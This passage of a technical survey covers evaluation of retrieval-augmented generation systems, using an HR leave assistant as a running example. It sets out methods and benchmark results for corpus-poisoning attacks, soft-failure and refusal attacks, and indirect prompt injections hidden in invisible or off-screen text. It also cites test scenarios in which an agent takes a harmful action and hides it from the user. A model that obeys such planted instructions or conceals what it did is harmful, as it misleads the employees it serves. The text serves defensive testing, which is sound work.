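GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. With half credit for partial support, its labels for the from-scratch sentences average 0.64, while the assessors' average 0.53. A system could therefore pass a threshold of 0.60 when GPT-4o judges it and fail when the assessors do. The two still ranked the submissions in a similar order, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79.

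To find out whether GPT-4o or the original assessor was right when they disagreed, Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the disputed sentences without help. For the first group of questions, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the sentences and with the original assessor on 31%. For the second group, the figures were 52% and 37%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that a model can be a reliable alternative to human assessors for this task.

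The assessors made mistakes. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the cited passage stated this, but the assessor chose "no support". Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes skimmed the passages or relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o also had weaknesses, such as treating "police" and "security specialists" as the same, overlooking the end of a sentence, and giving partial credit to a passage that only had a similar theme.

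The second check is limited evidence, however, because it relied on one person and left out the sentences on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, where both could be wrong. If they were right whenever they agreed, and the additional person was always right, GPT-4o would have been correct on about 78% of the from-scratch sentences and the assessors on about 70%. Even under these favorable assumptions, GPT-4o would have mislabeled more than one sentence in five. Thakur and colleagues also found that another model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors, but this may only mean that the two models make similar mistakes.

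The rise from 56% to 72% agreement doesn't prove that GPT-4o's labels helped people judge better. The labels may have drawn assessors' attention to support they would otherwise have missed, or they may have acted as an anchor, so that assessors accepted a doubtful label unless it was clearly wrong. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, warns that people tend to trust a computer's suggestion more than they should. The two groups also covered different questions, which could account for some of the difference. To separate these explanations, people would have to label the same sentences with and without GPT-4o's labels. For a golden set, it is safer to have people finish their labels before they see the judge's verdicts, because the verdicts can sway their labels and so inflate the judge's score.

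### The dispute over machine-made relevance judgments

Researchers disagree most about using models to label passages as relevant, because modern retrievers often use the same kind of model to rank them. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) make the case for machine labels in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They evaluated 77 runs from TREC 2024 with UMBRELA, a tool that instructs GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 to 3. On 27 questions that NIST's assessors had also labelled, ranking the runs by nDCG gave nearly the same order with human and machine labels (tau of 0.890), but tau averaged only 0.553 on single questions.

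Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that machine labels can replace human ones for comparing whole runs. They also tried two mixed methods. In one, UMBRELA discarded the passages it judged irrelevant, and assessors labelled the rest without seeing its grades. In the other, assessors saw the grades and could change them. Neither method brought the rankings noticeably closer to those from purely human labels, so they doubt that the extra human work is worthwhile. UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors, partly because it drew inferences they would not. For a question about disposing of electronic devices, for example, it gave the highest grade to a page about recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor marked as irrelevant.

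Two people would not produce identical rankings either. Upadhyay and colleagues had no second assessor for comparison, but *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) cites an older TREC comparison in which two sets of human labels gave a tau of 0.896 and a kappa of 0.52. Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest a tau of about 0.9 as the minimum for replacing people, which UMBRELA nearly reaches. On individual passages, UMBRELA's kappa in earlier tests was 0.4 to 0.5 for yes-or-no labels and 0.3 to 0.4 for four grades. At TREC 2025, which used five grades, the best automated entries matched the assessors' grades only 30% to 34% of the time, according to Upadhyay and colleagues.

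Weak labels can still produce a good ranking of retrievers because errors on individual passages tend to cancel out over many questions. The critics argue that these errors consistently favor one type of retriever, in which case they would not cancel out.

Soboroff, who also co-wrote the 2024 study, argues that labels limit what a test can measure. A retriever that matched the labels exactly would get a perfect score, so even a better retriever could not score higher. If a model wrongly labels the staff FAQ as irrelevant, a better retriever that returns it loses credit, just as it does when nobody has labelled the FAQ. Human labels contain such errors too, but they at least represent the people the system serves. With machine labels, a retriever built on a newer, better model may score lower than one that repeats the older model's mistakes.

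Soboroff also points out that judging relevance and retrieving passages are the same task, so a developer who trusts a model to judge relevance should use it to rank the passages. The model can then no longer serve as an independent test. He makes an exception for a judge that has better information about the test questions than the retriever has, for instance because it was trained on human labels for those questions. By that reasoning, a judge that receives the personnel department's list of correct facts is safer than one that receives only the question and the passage.

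*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) tested the objection on the TREC 2024 results. Very weak systems are easy to tell from good ones, so including them raises the overall correlation. Among the 20 best runs, tau was only 0.51. A team at Clarke's university built one run to exploit the test by using GPT-4o to judge passages and ranking them by its judgments. That run came fifth with machine labels but 28th with human labels.

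Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. The systems improved according to human labels, but UMBRELA became a poor test of them. The tau between its ranking and the human ranking fell to 0.44 among the top 20 systems and to -0.40 among the top five, so it put most pairs of those five in the opposite order from the human ranking. Twelve systems had a nearly perfect nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, but 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

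Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that the low correlations among the best runs are partly noise, because 27 questions are too few to separate systems of similar quality. Noise does not explain the inflated scores in the simulation. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) considers another defence, that a judge may be too expensive to run on a whole collection and so could not replace the retriever. But it notes that this defence fails if the system uses the judge only to reorder a few documents, and many retrievers now work this way.

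*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that on Portuguese collections, machine and human labels produced much the same ranking of systems by nDCG and mean reciprocal rank, but not by precision or recall at 10. A developer who relies on recall at 5 therefore can't assume that a judge validated with nDCG will be reliable for that metric.

For the leave assistant, people can label the passages for a release test. Machine labels are more useful for frequent checks between releases, and should preferably come from a different model than the one that ranks the passages. Even models from different developers can make the same mistakes, as GPT-4o and Llama may have done on the disputed TREC sentences.

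## Testing with poisoned documents

Grounding scores can't detect a planted falsehood, so testers add false documents to a copy of the collection and compare the system's answers before and after.

### Asking the same questions before and after

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the targeted version of this test. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants documents meant to make the system give that answer. With five planted documents per question in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time.

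For the leave assistant, the test would have four steps:

1. The testers choose questions whose correct answers the personnel department has listed, and pick a false answer for each, such as "20 days".
2. They ask the questions with the clean collection and save the answers and the retrieved passages.
3. They add the planted documents to a copy of the collection, index it in the usual way and ask again with the same settings.
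4. They compare the two answers to each question.

The clean run prevents ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) started with 500 random questions from each question set, removed any for which the clean system already gave the false answer, and drew 100 from the rest. The clean run also shows how much damage the attack did. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, their system answered 82% of questions correctly before the PoisonedRAG attack and 27% after it. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by 55 points, and the other 18 points of error were there before it.

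With 100 questions, a success rate of 62% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 71%, so small differences between attacks or defences may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues ran each test five times, which evens out random variation in the model's answers but doesn't make up for having few questions.

### Settings that change the result

A success rate is hard to interpret unless the testers also report the conditions of the test.

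| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal | A particular false answer, a refusal, or an answer too vague to use |
| The attacker's knowledge | Whether the attacker knows the exact questions, the contents of the collection and the workings of the retriever |
| Planted documents | How many there are for each question |
| The collection | Its size, and how many documents give the correct answer to each question |
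| Retrieval | The retriever, the size of the passages, any reranking, and the number of passages that reach the generator |
| Models | The exact versions of the generator and the judge |

Because these settings vary so much, Xu and colleagues warn against ranking attacks or defences by success rates from different studies. They list a 97% success rate for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, but Zhang and colleagues ran the original code with different models and got 62%. Other combinations of models for preparing the attack and answering the questions gave 63% to 85%.

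Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 combinations of settings. A retriever that follows links between documents was 17 percentage points less likely than the keyword method BM25 to return a planted passage. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the likelihood by 9 points. The choice of generator had more effect on what the system did after retrieval, including how often it declined to answer.

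Testers should include every step that the released system uses. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that many attacks whose documents rank high at first become much weaker after reranking, and that passage size also makes a large difference. A test that stops at the first ranking could therefore exaggerate the danger. But Nie and colleagues also built an attack that succeeded much more often under these conditions, so adding a reranker does not replace testing.

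Most published tests assume the attacker knows the questions in advance. Xu and colleagues found that 14 of 15 evaluation studies mainly used fixed questions or cases. Employees word the leave question in many ways, and an attacker may want to mislead all of these employees. Testers can get a better estimate by planting documents written for one wording and then asking the question in several others. They can also ask it at the end of a conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks worked less well in conversations, where the system rewrites each question before searching.

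### Accuracy, attack success rate and retrieval F1

Two of the three measures Zhang and colleagues use are accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly, and attack success rate, the share for which it gives the attacker's chosen answer. The two may not add up to 1, because the system can also refuse or make a different mistake.

Retrieval F1 measures how well the planted passages get through the retriever. It combines precision and recall, counted here for planted passages instead of relevant ones:

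$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{Precision}\times\text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}}$$

The tester averages F1 over all the questions. A high average is bad here because it means the retriever returned the attacker's text. Suppose a tester plants three false passages about leave and two of them reach the top five. Precision is 2/5, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.50. If the tester had planted only one passage, F1 could not exceed 0.33, even if that passage ranked first. F1 scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same numbers of planted and retrieved passages. Pereira and colleagues avoid this problem by recording whether at least one planted passage reached the top results.

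Some of Zhang and colleagues' results show how the three measures help locate a failure. "Medium" is a version of Natural Questions with extra correct documents.

| Attack and conditions | Retrieval F1 | Attack success | Accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, original collection | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.27 | The retriever let the planted text through and the generator usually followed it |
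| Phantom, original collection | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | The planted text never reached the generator |
| Phantom, different similarity formula | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 | The planted text got through and the generator nearly always followed it |
| PoisonedRAG, medium | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.65 | Less planted text got through and the generator seldom followed it |
| CorruptRAG-AK, medium | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.36 | Little planted text got through, but the generator often followed it |

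The two Phantom rows show why the attack success rate alone can mislead. In the first, the attack failed because the retriever never passed the planted text to the generator, but a developer looking only at the success rate might conclude that the generator had resisted the attack. A different way of calculating similarity between vectors raised the rate from 0% to 97%. To test the generator separately, the developer can put a planted passage directly into the prompt.

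In the fourth row, 24% of the answers were neither correct nor the one the attacker wanted. Planted documents can cause this by pushing correct documents out of the results. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) therefore measures both how much planted text enters the results and how much genuine evidence remains. If a planted page about leave replaces the passage with the 31 March deadline, the assistant may ignore the false rule but still leave out the deadline.

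### RAG Security Bench and the effect of more correct documents

RAG Security Bench, a benchmark built by Zhang and colleagues, covers 13 attacks. Seven are meant to make the system give a particular false answer, three to make it refuse to answer, and three to make it refuse whenever a question contains a certain phrase. Some of the attacks use text containing instructions to the model, and these need separate tests.

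The benchmark uses five public question sets, each with a collection of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. Each set also has two expanded versions, one adding 5 texts that support the correct answer to each test question and the other adding 30. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions when GPT-4o-mini answers from the top five passages.

| Attack | Goal | Original | Medium: 5 correct texts added | Large: 30 correct texts added |
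|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | False answer | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | False answer | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| JamOracle | Refusal | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Even the large version added only 3,000 texts to a collection of almost 2.7 million, an increase of about 0.1%. How easily an attacker can poison a collection therefore depends much more on how many documents give the correct answer to the question than on the collection's total size. In the original collection, the system retrieved only one correct text for most questions, which left room for planted texts among the top five. The additional correct texts took some of those places and gave the generator more evidence against the false answer.

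Retrieving more passages has a different effect from adding correct documents. In the original collection, most attacks stayed about as effective when the system retrieved more, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. In the expanded versions, retrieving more brought in additional planted text, but most attacks became no more successful because correct text came with it. The exceptions were two versions of CorruptRAG, which were more successful on the medium expansion when the system retrieved more.

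In a related result, Pereira and colleagues found that giving the system a second, clean copy of its collection lowered the planted passages by about 1.7 places in the ranking on average. Poisoning the second copy as well almost cancelled the benefit, so a second copy offers little protection if the same people can edit both.

The added texts in RAG Security Bench may have helped more than ordinary documents would. GPT-4o-mini wrote them to support the correct answer, and Zhang and colleagues made them closely match the test questions. A handbook chapter that mentions the leave rule in passing would be harder to retrieve. Staff also have to update every copy of a rule when it changes, and any copy they overlook becomes outdated.

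The result is a strong reason to run the pre-release test on the company's own collection. Testing on a few sample documents could overstate the assistant's vulnerability, while testing only well-documented rules could understate it. The developer can report success rates separately for questions with one correct document and questions with several.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ten generators, and all of them were vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly more resistant than the others, especially when the attack aimed to produce a false answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so a company should repeat the test with its own model.

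### Defences and their side effects

The benchmark includes seven defences. The table gives their results on the original Natural Questions collection against one attack meant to cause false answers and one meant to cause refusals.

| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG: success | PoisonedRAG: accuracy | JamOracle: success | JamOracle: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
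| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text with unnatural wording | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Norm filter | Removes text with unusually long vectors | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain its use of the passages and judge whether they help | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| AstuteRAG | Combines the passages with the model's own knowledge | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
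| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines the results | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| TrustRAG | Filters the passages, then adds the model's own knowledge | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Paraphrasing and the two filters gave almost no protection. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG stopped the refusals but not the false answers, so a developer who tested only one kind of attack would misjudge how well they work. Three of the more successful defences also let the model draw on what it learned in training. That seldom includes a company's own rules, so these defences may protect the leave assistant less well.

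TrustRAG had the best results but often made the system less accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that its filter often removed all five passages, even when none was planted. In the Phantom tests, adding TrustRAG lowered accuracy even though the retriever returned none of the attack's text. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.82 on Natural Questions and from 0.97 to 0.59 on HotpotQA, whose questions need evidence from several documents.

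Dahal and Xiong measure such side effects in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) by collecting four answers to each question, one for each combination of clean or poisoned retrieval with the defence off or on. They compare how many false answers the defence prevents with how many it introduces. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, their version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses, but that answer appeared in 20 others that had not contained it without the defence. The number of responses containing the attacker's answer therefore stayed at 60.

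That count came from a program that looked for the false answer's exact words. Dahal and Xiong then read the 40 changed responses and confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements but only 6 of the 20 new failures. In the other 14, the system had mentioned the false answer while doubting or rejecting it. A judge model that counted only answers endorsing the false claim found 35 successful attacks without TrustRAG and 11 with it. The defence therefore looks useless or effective depending on how the tester counts success, although the judge was uncertain about 9 or 10 responses in each group.

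Simply telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased its endorsements of the false answer, as counted by the judge, from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The generator was a small Llama model, and a stronger one might respond differently, but a developer shouldn't assume such a warning is harmless.

Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on the number of planted passages. One detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when the results contained one planted passage, but none when they contained five. Testers should therefore vary the number.

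Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, add that filters can do well in tests because the test documents differ from genuine ones in some obvious way that a real attacker could avoid. They reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences, and 12 did not report how often the defence wrongly flagged genuine documents at the setting used. For the leave assistant, that figure would show how often a filter hides the real policy from staff.

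### SafeRAG's four kinds of harmful content

An attacker may want something other than a false answer or a refusal. *SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese benchmark with four kinds of harmful content. It has 100 questions about news from August and September 2024, each with eight passages of genuine evidence.

| Kind | Content | Possible effect on the leave assistant |
|---|---|---|
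| Silver noise | Many passages that repeat part of the answer | It gives the five-day rule but omits the deadline |
| Inter-context conflict | A passage that contradicts a correct one | It says that 20 days carry over |
| Soft ad | Promotion mixed into factual text | It recommends a paid leave-planning service |
| White denial of service | A false warning that the evidence is unreliable | It refuses to answer |

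Liang and colleagues added this content to the collection, to the retrieved passages, and to the passages left after filtering. It did the most damage when added after filtering and the least when added to the collection, where the retriever did not return about half of the silver noise. A developer can compare the three results to see how much protection the retriever, the filter and the generator each provide.

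They score retrieval with a measure that rewards finding genuine evidence and avoiding harmful text:

$$\text{Retrieval accuracy}=\frac{\text{Recall of genuine evidence}+(1-\text{Recall of harmful text})}{2}$$

A retriever scores 0.5 whether it returns everything or nothing, so testers also need to see both recall figures. A judge model scores each answer by deciding which of several true and false statements the answer supports. The judge's results agreed with human labels in about 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the measure.

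The tests covered four retrievers, two filters and eight generators. All four kinds of content reduced answer quality, and no component was best against all four. A retriever that combined keyword and vector search with reranking was the most robust against silver noise but more susceptible than others to contradictions. A filter that compresses the retrieved text removed many ads and false warnings, but also details that the generator needed to give a full answer or resolve a contradiction. The other filter did little against ads or false warnings.

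Some of the smaller generators did better overall than GPT-4 and DeepSeek, with Baichuan 13B in the lead. Liang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may respond more readily to such content. These are older models, so the ranking is a poor basis for choosing a generator now. The tests were severe: by default, half of the passages the generator read were harmful. The results are therefore more useful for finding weak components than for estimating how often a real attack would succeed.

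### Refusals and vague answers

A denial-of-service attack makes the system refuse to answer. Testers usually count responses such as "I don't know" to questions that the system answered before the attack. The questions need the same wording in the runs with and without planted documents, because a phrase in the question can cause refusals by itself. When Zhang and colleagues added the trigger phrases for some of their attacks to the questions, the system often refused even without planted documents, so they had to choose separate questions for those tests.

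An attacker can also make the answers useless without causing refusals. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, call this a soft failure, in which the answer is fluent and on topic but doesn't give the information the user needs. When somebody asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California", for instance, the system discusses the song but gives no definite answer because the sources supposedly conflict. The leave assistant might say that carry-over rules depend on several factors and that staff should consider the relevant guidance. An employee would probably blame a gap in the documents, so the attack could go unnoticed for a long time.

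To measure soft failures, a judge model scores how useful each answer is. The score depends on whether the answer resolves the question, whether it gives specific facts, and how much of it is new information instead of padding. Very low scores indicate refusals, and somewhat higher scores count as soft failures. The test used 100 questions from each of three sets, with one planted document per question. The clean system had answered all of these questions properly. The table gives some of the results.

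| Generator and question set | Soft failures | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 92% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 82% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, financial questions | 98% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HotpotQA | 80% | 14% |

If a test counted only refusals, the attack on Llama-2-7B would appear to almost never work on Natural Questions, even though it made about nine in ten answers useless. A test that looked for a particular false answer could also miss the attack. These generators are small and several years old, and the tests on newer commercial models were limited, so the rates don't predict how a current system would perform. For test design, the gap between the two columns matters more than the rates themselves.

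Retrieving more passages didn't help here either. On Natural Questions, soft failures in Mistral-7B rose from 86% with four passages to 92% with ten.

A tester can catch these failures by running a coverage test before and after planting the documents. The vague answer about leave gives neither the five days nor the 31 March deadline, so its Vital Strict score falls from 1 to 0. The score would also fall to 0 if the assistant refused or said "20 days", so the tester still has to record which of these happened. A reply that the documents don't settle the question also scores 0, but it is the right response if the planted page has pushed the real policy out of the results. To tell that case from a soft failure, the tester can check whether the current policy was still among the retrieved passages.

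## Testing with injected instructions

In the leave example, several steps must succeed before the instruction hidden in the holiday planner can send an employee to an outside website. As with poisoned documents, testers who record only the final answer can't tell what stopped a failed attack, or whether it would also stop the next one.

### Four stages with separate rates

| Stage | What has to happen | How testers can check it |
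|---|---|---|
| Processing | The hidden text is still there after software has extracted and cleaned the planner's contents | Search the index for the text |
| Retrieval | The retriever returns the passage that contains it | Look through the saved passages for each question |
| Obedience | The model does what the text orders | Compare the model's answer or its requests to other software with the order |
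| Effect | The attacker's goal comes about | Check whether the employee's screen shows a working link |

Suppose testers plant an instruction in 100 documents and ask one question aimed at each. The text survives processing in 80 documents, and the retriever returns 40 of those. The model obeys 10 times, but the chat window blocks the outside link in 4 of the 10 cases. The overall success rate is the product of the four rates:

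$$\frac{80}{100}\times\frac{40}{80}\times\frac{10}{40}\times\frac{6}{10}=\frac{6}{100}$$

Knowing all four rates helps when the system changes. If the company switched to a file converter that kept all the hidden text, and the other rates stayed the same, the attack's overall success rate would rise from 6% to 7.5%, even with the same model.

Testers can't judge the first stage by looking at a document. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, but one contained an extra problem that was invisible to readers and readable by text-extraction software. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, solved the hidden problem. They also solved the visible problems correctly, so a check of those answers would have found nothing wrong. The demonstration was small and the task harmless, but the leave planner could carry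 an instruction past a human reviewer in the same way.

The last two stages are easy to confuse. *CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, counts an attack as successful if the model's first request to use a tool matches what the injected text asked for. No software carries out the request, so the count measures whether the model obeys the injected text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard for a public competition. In most of its 41 scenarios, software checked that the AI agent had taken the harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read, and a judge model checked that the agent's reply gave the user no sign of it. The attack therefore failed if the agent took the action but told the user about it.

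Tests can use even finer stages for an assistant that can send email. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), Microsoft's LLMail-Inject data has six labels, including whether the message went to the right address, and fewer than 1% of attempts fully succeeded.

### Placing the text straight into the prompt

Many tests skip the first two stages by putting the injected text directly into the prompt. In the example with 100 documents, such a test might find that the model obeys 25% of the time (10 of 40) and that the attack reaches its goal 15% of the time (6 of 40). Neither rate accounts for how often the injected text reaches the model. The model read the text from only 40 of the 100 documents, so the attack's success rate against the whole system is only 6% (6 of 100).

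In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of testing seven published attacks that try to make a shopping assistant recommend a chosen product. They first guaranteed the product a place among ten candidates, which a reranker then put in order. Next they put the altered product description into the collection, indexed it again and ran the full search. The chosen products had ranked tenth before the attacks, and only the top five reach the generator, so the unattacked system would not have recommended them.

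| Attack and test, with keyword search | Among the ten candidates | Among the five that the generator read | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed wording, place guaranteed | 100% | 65.0% | 41.0% |
| One fixed wording, full search | 50.5% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| Average of seven attacks, place guaranteed | 100% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| Average of seven attacks, full search | 77.0% | 26.8% | 21.4% |

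In the full search, the fixed wording usually failed because it wasn't retrieved, so the generator never read it. When the generator did read it, the attack succeeded about 77% of the time in the full search (12.0 out of 15.5) and 63% of the time when the text was guaranteed a place among the retrieved documents. The generator was no more resistant in the full search, so a change to the retriever could make the attack succeed more often again.

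Skipping retrieval doesn't always exaggerate the threat. One of the seven attacks did slightly better with the full search (48.0%) than without it (44.5%). All the results come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which served as both reranker and generator, so more or fewer attacks could fail in another system.

The choice of planted text matters just as much. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that retrievers never returned ordinary planted text for natural questions but nearly always returned text optimised for retrieval. If the leave assistant's testers plant only ordinary text, an attack success rate of zero may reflect their lack of effort more than the system's safety. Direct placement is a useful second test because it estimates the damage if an attacker gets past the retriever. Dziemian and colleagues placed every injection directly, and they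 describe their results as an upper bound on what a single attempt can do, not a forecast of real attacks.

### What an attack success rate counts

The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate:

$$\text{Attack success rate}=\frac{\text{attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

The success rate needs a definition of both an attempt and a success. In the example with 100 documents, the rate is 6% if every question counts as an attempt and 15% if only questions with a retrieved injection count. If obeying the injected instruction is enough to count as a success, the same results give 10% and 25%.

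The number of tries matters too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined studies of jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its own rules. One study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its new method and 0.31 for an older one. But the new method had 392 outputs per request to choose from, while the older one had a single output. If each try has an independent probability $p$ of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is:

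$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 1% and 392 tries, this is 98%. Repetition alone could therefore account for much of a gap between two methods.

An attacker who plants a document gets another try, without further work, each time an employee asks about leave. If the hidden order in the planner worked 1% of the time, and each question were independent, it would have a 63% chance of misleading at least one of 100 employees. A company should therefore know both the attack's success rate per question and the chance of at least one success over a realistic number of questions.

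Real attempts are not fully independent. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five injected tasks against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. Some tasks must have remained hard however often the testers tried them.

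The five tasks also differed greatly in the harm they would do. One was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, and another was to send out the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. A company can learn little about its risk from an average over these tasks. CAISI notes that the rate for stealing data was low but the consequences would be serious, while running a malicious program had both a high rate and serious consequences. For the leave assistant, the rate for showing a bad link should be separate from the rate for disclosing payroll records.

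Averages can also hide a weak point in a strong model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that a model turns into compliance records. The injections' average success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 was 10.7%, but four kinds succeeded only 0% to 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have succeeded well above the average.

The measured success rate also depends on how testers decide whether an attack succeeded. In *INFUSE* (2026), which covers many kinds of agent, 19.6% of runs were classed as compromised using a judge model and 15.4% using a set of fixed rules. Judging errors can distort comparisons even when a judge is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on both. The measured rates are 60% for one system and 46%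 for the other because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

An attack can also do harm without achieving its goal. *INFUSE* reports that attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but the share of user tasks the model completed fell from 75.0% without injections to 52.6% with them. Running the coverage tests with and without the injection, as with poisoned documents, would measure this loss in the leave assistant.

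### Controls and hard negatives

A control is a copy of the test document with harmless text in place of the injected instruction. Like the clean run in tests with poisoned documents, it keeps testers from counting ordinary behavior as a successful attack. For instance, if the real holiday planner already links to a booking website, the assistant may pass on that link without any injection. The control should be about as long as the attacked version, because extra text can change how a document ranks.

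Another check, which Dahal and Xiong use in their work on false facts, works equally well for injected instructions. They remove the planted passages from the saved results, keep the others in the same order, and ask the question again without a new search. They attribute the attacker's answer to the planted text only if the system no longer gives that answer.

Controls also show whether a filter blocks harmless documents. The filter in *CT0* caught 25 of 95 attack texts and blocked none of 28 controls. With so few controls, the true rate at which it blocks harmless documents could still be as high as one in ten.

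Most controls are easy for a filter because they contain nothing suspicious. Hard negatives are harmless texts that resemble an attack, and company documents contain many of them. For example, staff need to read the instruction "Disregard last year's form and send the new one to your manager by 31 March", so a filter that removes it makes the leave assistant worse. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a real case in which a user asked an agent to copy the ingredients from a biscuit recipe to a shopping list, and the filter mistook the cooking steps for an injection.

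Some published false-alarm rates are high:

| Harmless texts | Detector or defence | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2,386 security documents, many of which quote or discuss attacks | A small word-based classifier | 51.9% |
| The same documents | Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | 21.3% |
| Ordinary retrieved passages | A combination of several defences | 5.7% |

The first two figures come from *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) and the third from *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), which attributes most of its false alarms to instruction-like wording, for example in technical manuals. A company that keeps its security training material in the same collection as its leave policy should expect more false alarms than the last row shows.

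Training a detector on hard negatives helps mainly with similar texts. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) added 419 hard negatives to one detector's training data. The detector's false-alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on texts from the same curated source, but hardly fell on 872 harmless texts from elsewhere. Hard negatives for a release test should therefore come from the company's own documents, and the detector's developers should not have trained on them.

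The mix of attacked and harmless documents in the test also affects what share of a detector's alarms are false. When half of the documents contained attacks, only about 3% of the alarms from Yin and colleagues' best detector were false. When one document in ten contained an attack, 29% of the same detector's alarms were false. Attacks are probably far rarer in a company's collection. If one document in 10,000 contained an attack, a detector that caught 95% of attacks and flagged 3% of harmless documents would raise over 300 false alarms for every real one. A developer can avoid being misled by reporting the share of harmless documents that the detector flags, which doesn't depend on the mix.

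### OpenRAG-Soc's test of three defences

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) combines many of these elements in a benchmark called OpenRAG-Soc. It has 6,200 pages in the style of social media, each with a harmless control, and includes harmless imperatives as hard negatives. Software extracts the text, a retriever returns the top few passages, and a generator answers from them, so the test covers processing, retrieval and obedience. An attack counts as successful if the model follows the injected instruction, even if nothing happens as a result.

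The benchmark tests three defences. The first cleans each web page by removing parts that readers can't see. The second normalizes characters by removing invisible ones and replacing unusual lookalikes. The third requires a citation in every sentence of the answer and makes the model rewrite any sentence without one. All the tests, including those in the column without defences, used a prompt that told the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

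| Where the page carries the instruction | No defences | Page cleaning | Character normalization | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
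| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

The three defences together cut the average by about four fifths. Each of the two clean-up methods worked on some kinds of page and did almost nothing on others. Neither helped much with labels for screen readers, so the fall from 9.6% to 5.1% there probably came mostly from the citation rule. But the table has no column for that rule alone.

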